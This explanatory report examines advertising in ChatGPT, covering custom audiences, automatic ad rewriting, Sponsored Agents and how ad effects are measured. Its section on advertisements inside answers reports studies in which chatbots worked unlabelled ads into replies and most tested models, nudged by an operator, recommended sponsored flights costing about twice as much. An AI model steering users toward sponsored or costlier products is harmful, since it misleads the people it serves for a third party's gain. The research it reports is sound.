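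OpenAI told 404 Media that being on a list doesn't by itself cause someone to see an advertisement, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) gives a fuller version of the reply, which adds that advertisers can't see which people matched. But advertisers can keep using the audience created from a file in later campaigns after the file is deleted. OpenAI's help page for users also doesn't explain whether turning off personalisation removes somebody from advertisers' lists.

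An advertiser can also learn about the people who respond to an advertisement, as Matz and colleagues warned about links shown only to likely introverts. The chain could create an advertisement with its own link, limit it to customers who haven't bought for two years, and ask for it to appear in conversations comparing electric bikes. A customer who clicks the link and then logs in to the chain's website has probably been discussing electric bikes with ChatGPT. The chain never sees the chat, but it can add the customer's likely interest to its database.

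On 16 September OpenAI connected its advertising more directly to customer databases. *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced the software maker HubSpot as OpenAI's first CRM partner. Choi Hyo-kyung reports for the South Korean site iNews24 (2026) that HubSpot's users can connect their ChatGPT advertising account, create advertisements, see the results and follow up sales leads without leaving the software. None of these functions requires OpenAI to hand over conversations. Custom audiences use only a small part of a CRM record, so OpenAI learns that Nadia is on a list but doesn't receive her three years of purchases. CommPro's *ChatGPT Ads Get Personal with New Custom Audiences* advises companies to remove sensitive notes from the file before uploading it, because the system needs only identifiers.

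That makes the choice of list important. OpenAI's examples follow the common practice of targeting likely buyers. It suggests doubling bids for high-value customers and multiplying them by five for people who have engaged with the brand before. But L'Occitane's mailings and the phone company's texts show that such customers may be hard to influence. A company that had measured responsiveness in its own experiments could upload a list based on responsiveness instead, and the auction would work the same way.

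### Who sees the advertisements

Advertisements sold through the auction may also reach some groups of users more than others. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans.

A difference between groups in the advertisements they see would not by itself show that OpenAI or its advertisers intended it. On Facebook, for example, the audiences for Detroit's job advertisements became unbalanced although the city hadn't asked for that. Suppose people with lower incomes saw more advertisements in ChatGPT. Income isn't among the signals OpenAI lists, so the difference might come from what these people discussed or where they lived. Companies selling cheap goods might write broader hints, or bid more for questions about saving money. The system might also have learned that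 certain conversations produce more clicks.

Outside auditors can see only which advertisements an account receives. To find out why an advertisement appeared, they would need the bids, hints and relevance scores from each auction. A large number of advertisements can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Forty advertisements shown to one account are not independent tests, because they come from the same person's conversations and often concern the same subjects.

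People who can't afford an ad-free plan already see more advertisements than people who can. If the auction also led to poorer users of the free plan seeing more advertisements, even without anyone intending it, the poorest users would see the most advertising while asking for advice.

### Rewriting the advertisement

In September OpenAI also introduced optional software that adapts an advertisement's headline and description to the conversation and translates them into the user's preferred language, Li Jia reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (2026). OpenAI later emailed advertisers to say that these "creative enhancements" would be on from 30 October unless they opted out, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (Schwartz, 2026). Southern (2026) confirmed the change on that date in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*.

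Besides rewording an advertisement, the software can resize its images and change the page it links to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Engage's *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026) describes the rewriting as happening in real time. The bicycle chain might submit "Electric bikes from €1,200", and Nadia might see "A light electric bike for your 9 km commute" instead.

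This is tailoring in the full sense, and it could avoid the travel company's retargeting mistake, because a conversation often reveals how close someone is to a decision. Someone who asks where to go in March needs a different advertisement from someone who asks which of two hotels has the larger pool, and the software can tell them apart without a stored profile.

Rewriting an ad to fit the user better doesn't guarantee more sales. If the rewritten ad promises Nadia a light bike and the chain's cheapest model weighs 27 kilograms, it could put her off, as the outdoor retailer's "for you" messages may have done with some customers. If every user sees slightly different words, an advertiser whose sales rise can't tell whether the product, the audience or the rewriting was responsible unless some randomly chosen users see the original.

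OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents with some American advertisers. After clicking an advertisement, the user can talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business and ask, for example, how two products differ. Li reports that OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and from the user's earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's help page for users, when people message a business through an advertisement, the business sees only those messages.

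Conversations with Sponsored Agents resemble those in the political experiments, which persuaded people more than short texts did. Unlike participants in those experiments, people who open a Sponsored Agent have chosen to hear a sales pitch. They know that a company is behind the agent and are probably already interested, which could make them easier to persuade or more sceptical. The agent is separate from the original chat, but users may repeat what they said there. Nadia may tell the chain's agent about her budget and her fear of theft because she wants a useful answer, and the chain could then store both. Meta's Business Agent also lets companies run personalised conversations with customers, according to *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* by the IPA, the British advertising industry's professional body.

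### Advertisements inside the answer

OpenAI says that its chat model and its advertising run on separate systems, and that advertisers can't shape or rank the answers. By default, ChatGPT can't see the advertisement below its reply, though a user can share it and ask about it. The company chose this separation, and nothing technical prevents an assistant from recommending a sponsor's product in its own words. Researchers have tested what happens when one does.

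Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. They assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements, and they rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly than answers with none. When they learned that the chatbot had been advertising to them, they described it as manipulative and intrusive. Adding advertisements only slightly affected the models' scores on standard tests, so a company could add them without making its assistant noticeably worse.

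Participants may have preferred hidden advertisements because an answer that names a particular product can seem more useful than general advice, and readers who don't know that somebody paid for the mention have no reason to discount it. The experiment can't show whether personalisation helped, because no group received advertisements chosen without personal data. It also didn't measure what people bought.

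Other experiments have tested whether models will carry out such a scheme. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 leading models, as an operator might, to favour sponsored flights. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, according to the summary in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That paper repeated the work and found that a request of about 30 tokens for a table comparing the options defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table puts the prices side by side, which makes a costly choice harder to justify. But users who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to ask for one.

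An assistant can also favour expensive products when nobody pays it to. Researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 tests on 13 models, using fictional user profiles that included details of money and work. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to low-income users, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Some of this could be good service, since richer travellers may well prefer a more comfortable flight, but not if the user asked for the cheapest. Even if advertisers are kept out of the answers, a user's profile can still affect how much the assistant encourages them to spend.

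Paid material might also reach an assistant's answers without its provider selling any advertising. The IPA describes how TIME magazine creates versions of its articles for AI software to read, in which brands can pay to include sponsored information. When an assistant summarises such an article, it may drop the "sponsored" label. The search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material. OpenAI's promise covers the advertising it sells, so guarding against this kind of influence would take separate checks on the sources ChatGPT reads.

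### What the published results prove

*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes two ways OpenAI lets advertisers record what happens after a user clicks an ad. A pixel is code on the advertiser's website that reports visits and purchases. With the Conversions API, the advertiser's servers send the reports. These reports give OpenAI a record of whether a user bought the product, which most providers of assistants lack. OpenAI uses them to improve its choice of ads and gives advertisers only totals.

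The published results are mixed. OpenAI's August announcement mentions an online retailer whose return on ad spend (sales from ads divided by their cost) was three over 28 days. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports a reasonable click rate but problems after the click. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's search ads. One known advertiser paid $1.72 per click, so if its visitors spent the average $0.89, it earned 52 cents in sales for each dollar of advertising.

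These figures are compatible because OpenAI picked a success and Rijo used an average. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers says there are no performance benchmarks yet. Even a complete set of such figures would not show the ads' effect on sales, because return on ad spend counts every recorded sale, including those that would have happened without the ads.

Suppose a retailer spends $10,000 on advertisements, records $30,000 in sales and keeps 40% of sales as gross profit. Its return on ad spend is three, regardless of how many of those sales the advertisements caused. If they caused all the sales, they brought in $12,000 of gross profit and the retailer gained $2,000. If half the sales would have happened anyway, the advertisements brought in only $6,000 and the retailer lost $4,000.

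This mistake is especially likely with ChatGPT's advertisements. Someone who asks which electric bike to buy is close to buying one, and ChatGPT's own answer may name the same shop as the advertisement below it. OpenAI reports that, for one partner, more than 80% of the visitors from advertisements were new customers. That rules out regular customers as the main source of the traffic, but the new customers might have visited the shop anyway. Advertisers can also underestimate an advertisement's effect, since a user may read it, never click it and buy the bike in a shop a week later.

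CommPro gives better advice, telling advertisers to hold out 10% to 20% of their customer list. But it then recommends comparing people who saw the advertisements with people who didn't, which would bias the result. Customers see an advertisement only if they have a relevant conversation, so those who saw it were more interested from the start. The valid comparison is between everyone the company randomly included and everyone it held out, whether or not they used ChatGPT that month.

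That comparison is hard to make precise. Suppose 2% of customers would buy anyway, and the advertisement reaches only 5% of the list and raises the purchase rate among those it reaches to 2.5%. Across the whole list, the rate rises from 2% to 2.025%. Detecting this difference by the usual standards would take about 5 million people in each group, and OpenAI accepts at most 5 million in one upload.

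OpenAI could run the same test with far fewer people. Whenever an advertisement won an auction, the system could randomly withhold it from some users and record who they were. Comparing them with the users who saw it would leave out everyone who never had a relevant conversation, so about 14,000 people in each group would be enough. In October OpenAI announced wider measurement tools and more partnerships for attribution (assigning sales to advertisements) in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Attribution can identify which advertisement came before a sale, but only a randomised comparison like this one can show whether the advertisement caused it.

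Measuring what past chats add would require another experiment, in which OpenAI chose advertisements using past chats and memory for one random group of users and only the current conversation for another. Comparing people who left personalisation on with those who turned it off would be unreliable, because people who turn it off probably respond differently to advertising. Comparing Europe with the United States would have the same problem, and prices, shops and advertisers also differ between the two.
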